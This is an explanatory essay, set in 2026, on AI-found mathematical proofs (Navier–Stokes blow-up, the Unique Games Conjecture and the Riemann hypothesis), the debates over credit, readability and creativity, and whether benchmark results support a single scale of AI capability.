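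In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) says that the proof starts where his own stopped and gets further using techniques that specialists in operator theory probably know. But he also describes "a leap of intuition" at the crucial step, and after questioning ChatGPT for about an hour, he still could not see why anyone would have thought of trying it.

### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

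The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow. Mathematicians had long wondered whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some point. A much simpler equation shows how a quantity can become infinite in a finite time. If *v* starts at 1 and grows at the rate *v*², then *v* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. In a fluid, viscosity works against such growth, and nobody knew whether it always prevents blow-up.

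It does not always win, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI published a computer-checked proof of this on September 8. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Hours before OpenAI published it, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted about progress he had made with Alpöge. Their work built on a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa began.

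Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

How inventive the agents were depends on whether Buckmaster or OpenAI is right, and the public evidence does not settle that. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a plan that people had devised, which is a great technical feat but no evidence that AI can devise such plans. If OpenAI is right, this is a multiple discovery like Darwin's and Wallace's, and the agents deserve credit for the idea too, though several people were close to it.

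The race also changed how mathematicians claim a result. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes Lean as a new kind of time stamp, which lets people claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow. Buckmaster held back one result because the Lean check was unfinished. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had used AI heavily, announced a stronger solution that needs no outside force.

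Author lists are less help than usual in showing who did what, because the companies have different rules. OpenAI has named no human authors on the mathematical results it has posted since May. A spokesperson told Quanta Magazine that one such paper came from "everyone at OpenAI". Anthropic lists Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still lists people. David Holmes, who helped write a declaration on AI and mathematics that thousands of mathematicians have signed, notes that an author used to be someone who had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for mistakes and could answer questions. An AI can fill some of these roles without filling them all.

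### The Unique Games Conjecture

OpenAI released hundreds more papers on October 6, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had posed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which a player gives each object one of *k* colours. Each rule links two objects, and the colour of either one determines the colour the other must have. If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy, because the player can guess one object's colour and use the rules to work out the rest.

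According to the conjecture, the puzzle becomes extremely hard once a few rules have to be broken. For any small fraction ε, if there are enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which at least 1 − ε of the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which at most ε can. ("NP-hard" means at least as hard as a huge family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.) A fast method from the 1990s can split any network into two groups with at least 87.8% of the largest possible number of links between them. As a consequence of the conjecture, it is now certain that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard.

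Proving such a result requires finding a construction that translates problems already known to be hard into puzzles of this kind. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the construction in OpenAI's proof is completely new. The proof also has a Lean version.

This is the clearest statement from an expert that an AI proof of 2026 contains a new idea. It is one person's early reaction, but Moshkovitz was well placed to notice if the construction was already known.

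### The Riemann hypothesis

*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes the hypothesis as saying that the prime numbers never stray far from their expected pattern. The standard formula predicts 50,849,235 primes below one billion, about 1,700 more than the actual 50,847,534. The hypothesis implies that the error here is below about 26,000, and that for primes up to *X* it grows only slightly faster than √X.

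In the note accompanying the proof, Alpöge says he wanted to combine two ideas he had seen in a simpler setting, and he found the right place in number theory to try it. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. By his timeline, the main steps took about six weeks.

The proof derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a related result about the number of solutions to certain equations. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions. This method doesn't carry over directly to whole numbers, because it uses derivatives to identify repeated zeros and whole numbers don't have derivatives.

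The new proof gets a similar effect from a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each additional lift tightens the limit on *r*, the error in a weighted count of primes up to *X*, but it also adds a cost that grows with the square of the chain's length, *m*. In a drastically simplified form, the result is

m · r ≤ X + m², or r ≤ X/m + m

The right-hand side is smallest when m = √X, which gives r ≤ 2√X, an error of the size the hypothesis predicts. Claude suggested a chain of length √X. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but he also asked what else the length could have been.

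He released only the 17 million lines of Lean. He had also generated a document of more than 250,000 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but considered it too unreadable to publish. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked the code within a day. Dozens of people compiled it, two independent tools confirmed that it matched Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted it. Two of those checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker took 28 minutes to check the whole proof.

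Mathematicians agree much less about whether it contains a major new idea. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, writes that it so far appears to have needed no new kind of mathematics, and compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search in chess. Zador is not a mathematician, but the number theorist Filippo Nuccio had a similar impression of the proof's breadth, saying "it basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years". But the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to explanations of its "new ideas", and Alpöge calls one of the ideas from the simpler setting "new and shocking". Zador recalls that in March Tao thought any solution would probably require either new mathematics or a bridge between areas that nobody had linked before. The link between Stepanov's argument and theta lifts may be such a bridge.

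How much Claude could have done alone is also uncertain. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that AI could not have managed without Alpöge's extensive guidance. Quanta Magazine agrees that his expertise seems to have been necessary, unlike in other recent results. Alpöge's own account supports this for the start of the work, but much less for the end, where he says he had little mastery of the mathematics.

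This proof does answer one common objection to AI's successes in mathematics, that AI might just be solving the famous problems that happen to be easy for it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, for decades, as the result to watch for.

### Which kind of creativity the results show

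Boden's three kinds of creativity fit the five main results unevenly.

| Result | Best fit | Reason | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | Combinational | It brought algebraic number theory to a problem about points in a plane | Whether an expert in both fields would have found it easily |
| Jacobian | Exploratory | The counterexample belongs to a familiar class of maps | How the model found it |
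| Navier–Stokes (September) | Exploratory | The blowup is a solution of known equations | Whether the agents devised the method |
| Unique Games | Exploratory, perhaps transformational | The construction is new, but it does a job that people had already specified | Whether it changes how others work |
| Riemann | Combinational, perhaps transformational | It joins Stepanov's argument to theta lifts and much of modern number theory | Whether the substitute for repeated zeros is a basic new idea |

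*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) offers a different test. Some problems ask for a "witness", an example of a kind the problem has already named. Others can be solved only by inventing a new kind of object. By 1824 Niels Henrik Abel had shown that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree, but some of these equations can be solved that way, and nobody could say which. Évariste Galois explained the difference, which no list of examples could have done, by attaching to each equation a group, a new object that records the symmetries of its solutions.

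Gangloff observed in August that nearly all the best-known AI results are witnesses, meaning single examples that settle a question. The arrangement of points, the polynomial map and the exploding flow are all witnesses, and the construction for Unique Games is one in a looser sense. The Riemann proof is not, because no single example could establish a claim about all the primes.

Gangloff infers from this pattern that current systems recombine existing pieces, and that if so, they cannot reach a new kind of object however long they run. He acknowledges that the premise is a conjecture. The pattern could also come from how AI companies choose problems. They pick famous open ones because everyone will recognise a solution, and these problems usually specify what a solution would look like. If nobody asks the systems for new kinds of object, they will rarely be seen to produce any.

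### Whether an unreadable proof is an empty triumph

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that the Lean code lacks what makes a proof valuable:

1. A proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without having to trust anyone, because in principle they can check it themselves.
2. It can do this only if people can understand it and share its ideas.
3. Nobody understands the Lean code.
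4. Therefore the code is not a proof in the sense that matters to mathematicians.

They accept that formal proofs catch errors and that mathematicians constantly rely on each other's results outside their own fields. But they think that people should be able to go back and follow the argument, and that a proof should give them insight.

People can't read the code, but anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the check that found it correct, so they don't have to trust Alpöge or Anthropic. They do have to trust the checking software, but a long human proof requires trust in its referees, who are probably less reliable. Alessandro Masullo, working without AI, had also claimed to prove the hypothesis, in a 940-page manuscript that people could read. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) recounts how about ninety people and their coding agents translated the manuscript into Lean and found 293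 false statements. They also found that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so the manuscript didn't prove it.

The theorem's truth is also valuable on its own. Yates notes that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true. All of them now hold without that assumption.

The proof also soon became more readable. By the end of November, a team at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite it in about 300,000 lines, by McBurnett's count. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published a 265-page explanation, which AI models wrote under his direction, and a 45-page outline of the shorter version. The company Axiom had extended the method to a broader form of the hypothesis, assuming that three published theorems are correct. Other people can already build on the proof, so it would be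 strange to call it an empty triumph.

The premise that nobody understands the proof was still mostly true at that point, even though readable explanations were available. One of them lists steps that it leaves unverified, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Tao takes a similar view to De Toffoli and Duede without dismissing the achievement. In the July lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians on which his essay is based, he divides problem-solving into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting the community to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. At the last stage, which Tao calls canonicalization, a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". He thinks this stage is the most valuable and the one where AI can help least. AI systems themselves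 depend on it, because it produces the textbooks they learn from.

Counting solved problems used to be a reasonable way to judge progress, because solving a hard problem usually also produced new techniques, students and textbooks. Tao expects AI to break this connection. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, and predicts that proofs will accumulate faster than anyone can absorb them. He also worries about proofs that are too polished. Awkward passages in a human proof show readers where the author struggled, and Tao learned a lot as a young man by working through such passages in Jean Bourgain's papers.

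His rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result, even a computer-verified one, unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. Alpöge probably could not have given that talk in November. The rule makes sense for journals, whose readers have limited time. For a famous problem, though, it can delay other people's work. Rubinstein and Axiom could start only once the code was public.

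In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026), who makes popular videos about mathematics, suggests rewarding the later stages directly by giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", one that shows why someone would think of each step. Yuen found that OpenAI's quantum proof lacked such an explanation.

It is also what people need to judge how inventive a proof is. A proof of 17 million lines may contain a transformational idea, or it may combine thousands of known results with great skill, and Lean accepts it either way.

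### Proteins, stories and other work that no program can check

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. On November 24 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can design new proteins, which is normally a job for specialised models. The designs were meant to bind to chosen targets, as many drugs do, and laboratory tests found working designs for all five targets, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026). About 11% of the designs bound overall, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

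A success rate of 11% is practical here, though it would be useless in a proof. If the designs succeed independently, a laboratory that tests 20 of them has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds (1 − 0.89<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.90). Laboratory tests identify the designs that work, as a proof checker identifies valid proofs, but they are slower and more expensive.

The protein designs are less inventive than the mathematical results. People chose the targets, and specialised models helped to supply the sequences and pick the candidates. The designs follow the known rules of protein chemistry, so in Boden's terms they are exploration. A protein that binds is also far from being a medicine, since it may do nothing useful in the body or may be harmful. It is more interesting that a general model did this at all, because AlphaFold and its relatives had made biology look like a field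 for specialised models.

In art and fiction, the only check is human judgement, which is easily swayed. Aaronson describes an experiment in which someone posted a Monet painting online, said AI had made it, and asked what made it worse than a real Monet. Many art lovers explained at length that it was flat and lifeless. People also seem to make the opposite mistake. Several winning stories in the 2026 Commonwealth prize show strong signs of AI authorship, including heavy use of similes that make little sense. Praise or scorn for AI's creative work is therefore worth little unless the judges don't know who made it.

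It is hard to find an equally well-documented case from 2026 of an AI originating a scientific theory, a new kind of device or a research programme. The nearest thing to a research programme is the work people have built on AI results, such as Sawin's on sums and products. As with conjectures, a good theory or device from this year might not have been recognised yet.

### Proving, choosing questions and making concepts

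AI has found proofs that the most inventive humans tried and failed to find. The unit-distance model did so with no guidance beyond the problem itself. AI is not better than the best mathematicians at every proof, because three of the ten First Proof problems were not passed by any system, though their contributors had solved all ten. Still, an argument that AI cannot match great mathematicians now has to rest on something other than the difficulty of the theorems it can prove.

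In July Buzzard told Roytburg that machines are "abysmal" at asking questions, and that the ones they ask are boring, obviously true or obviously false. He observed that the Riemann hypothesis and Keller's conjecture are named after the people who posed them. In the same interview he said that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. That claim was out of date within four months, so his verdict on questions may not last either. But people chose the question in all five of the main results.

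Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to attack the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it found a different result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. It offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Nobody had asked for this result, so Claude must have recognised that it was worth keeping. This is a small sign of the taste needed to ask a good question, though Riemann had much more of it.

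Concepts may matter more than questions or proofs. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, written in April, the mathematician David Bessis illustrates this from his own career. He is best known for solving a long-standing conjecture about reflection groups, but he thinks his real innovation was a pair of definitions in an earlier paper that he never submitted to a journal. The definitions made that paper's main theorem easy to prove, and one of them became the "magic ingredient" in his solution to the conjecture. He calls the David who solved the conjecture "a social parasite" on the David who wrote the definitions.

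Bessis argues that mathematicians gave the prizes for theorems anyway because a solution to a big conjecture was good evidence that its author had found a new concept. He thinks that, with AI, a solution is no longer good evidence of this. He quotes Daniel Litt on the AI solutions to the first set of First Proof problems, from February. According to Litt, human authors often invented useful new objects and terms while solving a problem, whereas the models "usually just plow ahead".

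If Bessis is right, the theorems of 2026 are weaker evidence of inventiveness than they would have been from a person. A mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis working alone would almost certainly have invented new concepts to do it. Claude might have proved it by handling far more existing mathematics at once than any person can. According to McBurnett, Alpöge thinks mathematicians still lack the right concepts for the problem and expects much shorter arguments to follow.

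But Bessis and Litt described the models of early 2026, before Moshkovitz found a completely new construction in one of OpenAI's proofs. In July, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal this year, predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics and would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026).

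Other mathematicians will decide whether any of this year's AI proofs contains a great concept, by using it or ignoring it. According to the same essay, Abel's original proof about equations of the fifth degree is now essentially forgotten, while Galois's framework transformed algebra. The importance of Galois's work took a long time to become clear. He died in 1832, and his main work did not appear in print until 1846.

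## Whether AI capability can be measured on one scale

Mathematicians can take decades to recognise a great concept, as they did with Galois's, but people who build, buy or regulate AI want to compare systems within days of release, and they mostly rely on benchmarks. No single benchmark covers much, so several organisations combine many of them into one number. Two of the best-known indices come from the research group Epoch AI and from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led both indices (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026; Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

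One number can fairly summarize AI capability only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists have studied this question in people for more than a century, and researchers have begun to apply their methods to AI.

### The positive manifold

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern a positive manifold, meaning that scores on every pair of tests in a set correlate positively. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that it has appeared across many populations, cultures and sets of tests. Spearman explained this by proposing that every test draws on one general ability, which he called *g*, and on an ability specific to that test.

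A common way to look for a general factor is principal component analysis:

1. Rescale each test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Tests in different units then count equally.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.
3. Find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from one test-taker to another, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first component.
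4. Divide its variance by the total variance of all the tests. The result is the first component's share.

The share depends mainly on how strongly the tests correlate. Suppose there are *k* tests and every pair has the same positive correlation, *r*. The best weights are then equal, the weighted sum has a variance of 1 + (k − 1)r, and the total variance is *k*. The first component's share is therefore

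(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For twelve unrelated tests (r = 0), the first component accounts for only 8% of the variance. If r is 0.79, it accounts for about 81%. In people it typically accounts for 40–60%, which for twelve tests would mean correlations of about 0.35 to 0.56.

Factor analysis is a related method that divides up only the variation the tests share, leaving out what is specific to each test. Its percentages are therefore not directly comparable with those from principal component analysis.

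A single component can account for a large share of the variance even when the test-takers have narrow abilities. If we tested 50 pocket calculators of different speeds on addition, subtraction and multiplication, the fast ones would do best on all three tests. One component would then account for nearly all the variance, but every calculator would still be narrow. Krakauer makes a similar point about psychology, where "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has.

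### What researchers found in AI systems

In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analyzed the scores of 591 language models on twelve tests, treating each model like a human test-taker. Krakauer and Zhu report in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) that the average correlation between tests was 0.73 and that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call what they had measured "achievement" instead of intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to reason about something new.

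Krakauer used fewer models but followed them over time. Of 39 models from 2019 to 2025, 19 had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Krakauer then left out the science test and analysed four periods separately.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
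|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 companies were all improving their models in the same way, by building bigger networks and training them on more text, and then began to specialise. From late 2024 some models spent much longer reasoning before they answered, which helped more with hard mathematics than with recalling facts.

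The fall to 64% is very weak evidence for this, as Krakauer acknowledges, because it rests on four models. Four models can differ in only a few independent ways, so the first component's share would average roughly 60% even if their scores on the four tests were completely unrelated. The earlier fall, from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods using all five tests, is better evidence, though with seven models in each period, some of it could be chance.

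Krakauer also removed the first component and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer concludes that models gain one ability partly at the expense of another, but this doesn't follow, because removing an equally weighted sum from five tests forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, whatever the models are like. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming, so there seems to be some structure beneath the general factor.

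Zhu used a larger and more recent sample, the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of July 6, 2026. It had 96 entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks Zhu studied, though some were the same model with different settings for how long it reasons. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, so a general factor was still dominant. The formula gives 81% for twelve tests that all correlate at 0.79. The small difference arises partly because 0.79 is an average of rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models.

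Zhu tested in two ways whether one factor is enough. The structural test compares the data with random numbers. In random data with 96 entries and twelve tests, the variance of the second-largest component rarely exceeds 1.57. In the real data it was 0.91, so the test gave no reason to keep more than one factor.

In the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of paid or practical work, such as banking tasks, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variance, and three factors accounted for 81%. The three factors' advantage was small but unlikely to be due to chance. It disappeared when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, but those methods predicted less well overall. A single number therefore contained most, but not quite all, of the useful information in the scores.

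Other researchers have found more factors. Zhu cites one analysis that found three in 29 models and another that found eight in 60. The counts differ partly because the analyses used different rules for deciding which factors to keep. The results also depend on the choice of tests. *ADELE technical blog* points out that a set of tests has to cover most of the relevant abilities before factor analysis can reveal how they are organised. Psychologists needed decades to build such a set for people, and the right set for AI may be different.

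### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years. A test that was hard for GPT-4 may be too easy to separate the models of 2026, and today's hard tests would have given every model of 2020 a score of zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to join them into one long scale, which Epoch uses for its Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

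score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

On Ho and colleagues' original scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 would be expected to score 14% and GPT-5 57%. To estimate capabilities, difficulties and slopes, a computer adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the 1,324 real scores, which came from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

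The formula determines only the relative sizes of the differences in capability between models. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 10 to every C and D, or if you double every C and D and halve every slope. Epoch therefore had to choose a zero and a unit, as the inventors of temperature scales did, and it did so by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record score of 174, according to Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. That is 24 points above GPT-5, slightly more than GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but calling Fable 16% more capable than GPT-5 would be meaningless. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable a week later. The record before Fable's was GPT-6 Astra's 169, although the same model had scored 166 in September, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch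 AI explains that it fits all the scores jointly, so new results can change a model's score even if nobody has retested it.

Epoch also describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and a different curve could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. The order of the models is therefore more reliable than the distances between them.

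The index predicts scores fairly well, accounting on average for 81% of the variance in benchmarks with more than 40 results. But Ho and colleagues found consistent exceptions. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that involves interpreting images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the same data. The first component accounted for about half the variance, well below Zhu's 79.4%, which is another sign that the share depends on the choice of tests and models. The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at acting as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which is why Epoch called the component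 "Claudiness". GPT-5 and GPT-4o were among the lowest-scoring.

The index's main assumption is that a single number captures capability. Ho and colleagues write that this "is of course not the case" and that they chose it for simplicity. They also warn that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that many are unrealistic. Developers can optimise for well-known tests, which would make their models look more capable than they are.

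### What the general factor is

Even a very strong general factor does not show that there is one general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this objection to Spearman in 1916. He proposed that the mind contains many small, independent elements, later called bonds, and that each test draws on a different sample of them. Tests would then correlate because their samples overlap.

Suppose there are 100 independent, equally important bonds, and each test uses 60 of them at random. Any two tests share 36 bonds on average, so their scores correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. With twelve such tests, the first component would explain about 63% of the variance, even though nobody in this population has a general ability. For tests to correlate at 0.79, as in Zhu's data, each would need to use 79 of the bonds.

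Psychologists still disagree about whether Spearman or Thomson was closer to the truth. The same two explanations apply to AI. A model might have an underlying ability to reason that helps with everything, or it might have picked up a huge number of separate facts and methods, many of them useful on several tests. Language models learn from largely the same sources, so the second possibility is at least as plausible for them as for people.

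In AI, scores on different tasks may correlate for a third reason, which is that later models are better at everything. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, height correlates strongly with vocabulary, because older children are taller and know more words. Among children of the same age, the correlation nearly vanishes. Epoch AI warns of a similar problem with benchmarks whose results span many years, since models released years apart differ in performance on almost any task.

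Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variance in the first factor (R² = 0.505). Removing the trend over time lowered that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error was wide enough that the true fall could be zero. In Krakauer's five-test data, removing the trend lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations remained positive. Time therefore explains much of the general factor, but a general factor remains after the trend is removed.

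Model size explains some of the rest. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in an older set of models is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. Zhu reports that correcting for size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, but could not repeat this check on the newest models because companies now rarely publish the size of their best ones. Size is a rival explanation for the correlations, but it is also a cause of ability. If making a network bigger improves it at almost everything, it may be gaining something general.

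Epoch describes two possible worlds in which benchmark results would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises results everywhere. In the "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and companies can afford the work.

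Epoch considers Claudiness a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become equally good at advanced mathematics as a by-product. The difference persisted in September 2026. On Epoch's separate scales for each field, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, while Claude Fable 5.1 led in software by 167 to 164. This evidence is still modest, because the differences are small and both models are far ahead of their predecessors in both fields.

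Developers, unlike psychologists, could test this by making two identical copies of a model, giving one extra training in programming, and comparing the two copies' scores in law, chemistry and other subjects. If the extra training raised those scores nearly as much as it raised the programming score, that would be strong evidence for the deep world. The experiment would need tests of unusual skills that the model has not practised, and Epoch points out that outsiders can't tell which skills are unusual for a model without knowing its training data.

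### Whether any ranking depends on arbitrary weights

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel object to a single scale on different grounds in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They take general intelligence to be the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. Expressing this as one number requires deciding how much each goal and each environment counts, and they argue that any such weighting would be arbitrary.

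Consider two imaginary systems and two tests.

| | Mathematics | Software | Equal weights | 40% mathematics, 60% software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 60 | 75 | 72 |
| System B | 70 | 75 | 72.5 | 73 |

System A ranks above System B if mathematics counts for more than three-sevenths (about 43%) of the total, and below it if mathematics counts for less. The systems and their scores are the same either way, so the order depends entirely on a decision about how much mathematics matters.

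Real models have ranked in different orders on different tests. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index. On Artificial Analysis's index, Astra scored 61, five points behind Fable, according to Artificial Analysis's *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The two organisations use different tests and combine the results differently. In November GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, but it scored higher than Fable 5.2 on the company's separate tests of robotics (79 to 75) and of building interactive 3D scenes.

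The analysis behind the general factor finds the weights in the data, but someone still has to choose the tests. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. If the software test in the table became two tests with the same scores, and all three tests counted equally, System B would then be ahead, with an average of about 73 to System A's 70.

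Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence has the same problem. It gives more weight to environments that shorter programs can reproduce, but the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for playing chess makes chess a very simple environment and gives it a large weight. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the measure is subjective for this reason.

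The argument is much weaker when one system is at least as good as another at everything, because no set of positive weights can then put the worse system ahead. GPT-5 scored at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues measured, so it comes out ahead however one weights them. When two generations of models differ greatly, the newer one is often at least as good at everything, but this is rarely true among the leading models of a given month. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks would rank two randomly chosen models in opposite orders about 23% of the time, and much more often if the models were close in ability.

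Weights also stop being arbitrary when someone has a purpose for the system. A company that wants to automate software testing, for example, has good reason to give poetry no weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore strongest against the idea that one system is more intelligent than another regardless of purpose.

#### Realism and pluralism

This disagreement is partly about what intelligence is. Realists think it is a single quantity that any system can have more or less of. On their view, benchmarks measure that quantity, and poor benchmarks measure it inaccurately. Pluralists think there are many abilities, whose value depends on the setting, and that "intelligence" is a convenient name for the collection. They can still use an index, as economists use a consumer price index. That index usefully summarises thousands of prices, but it does not cause any of them, and a different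 basket of goods would give a somewhat different figure.

Krakauer is closer to the pluralists and would rather map the dimensions along which people, animals and machines differ. Spearman believed that *g* was real, and people who place a mouse, a chimpanzee and Einstein on one line seem to assume something similar.

The two views differ most in what they predict about untested tasks. If one ability is behind all the scores, a model with a very high overall score should also do well on a new task. If the index is only a summary, it can predict performance only on tasks similar to those it already includes. Realists have fairly good evidence in people, since Krakauer notes that different sets of tests give general factors that correlate with each other at more than 0.95. The September disagreement between Epoch and Artificial Analysis is not a fair comparison with that evidence, because it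 concerned the order of two nearly equal models, which even an excellent measure could not reliably rank.

### Jagged profiles

Pluralists can point to the jagged profiles of AI systems, which mix strengths and weaknesses in a way no person does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well it can operate a computer.

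Percentages on different tests are not directly comparable, because a test's designers can make it as hard as they like. The contrast is meaningful only relative to what people can do. Very few people could solve even one of the FrontierMath problems, whereas millions operate a computer all day. A person with Astra's mathematical ability could almost certainly manage a spreadsheet and a calendar.

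The Remote Labor Index tests AI models on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Claude Fable 5 successfully completed 16.1% of the projects in July 2026, and GPT-5.5 only 6.3%. The best result in October 2025 was 2.5%, so the weakness is shrinking quickly. In November Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch's work, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, and none met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee.

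Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this kind of mind "strange intelligence". They expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at things that seem obvious to people, so they conclude that such failures are not good evidence of low general intelligence. By the same reasoning, an excellent result on an IQ test is not good evidence of broad ability. AI enthusiasts tend to quote only the first conclusion, which supports their view, and sceptics only the second.

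Some of the jaggedness comes from the software around a model. For example, EconoTimes (2026) reports that Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from two setups of the same model. An index must use one setup or combine several, and that choice also affects the ranking.

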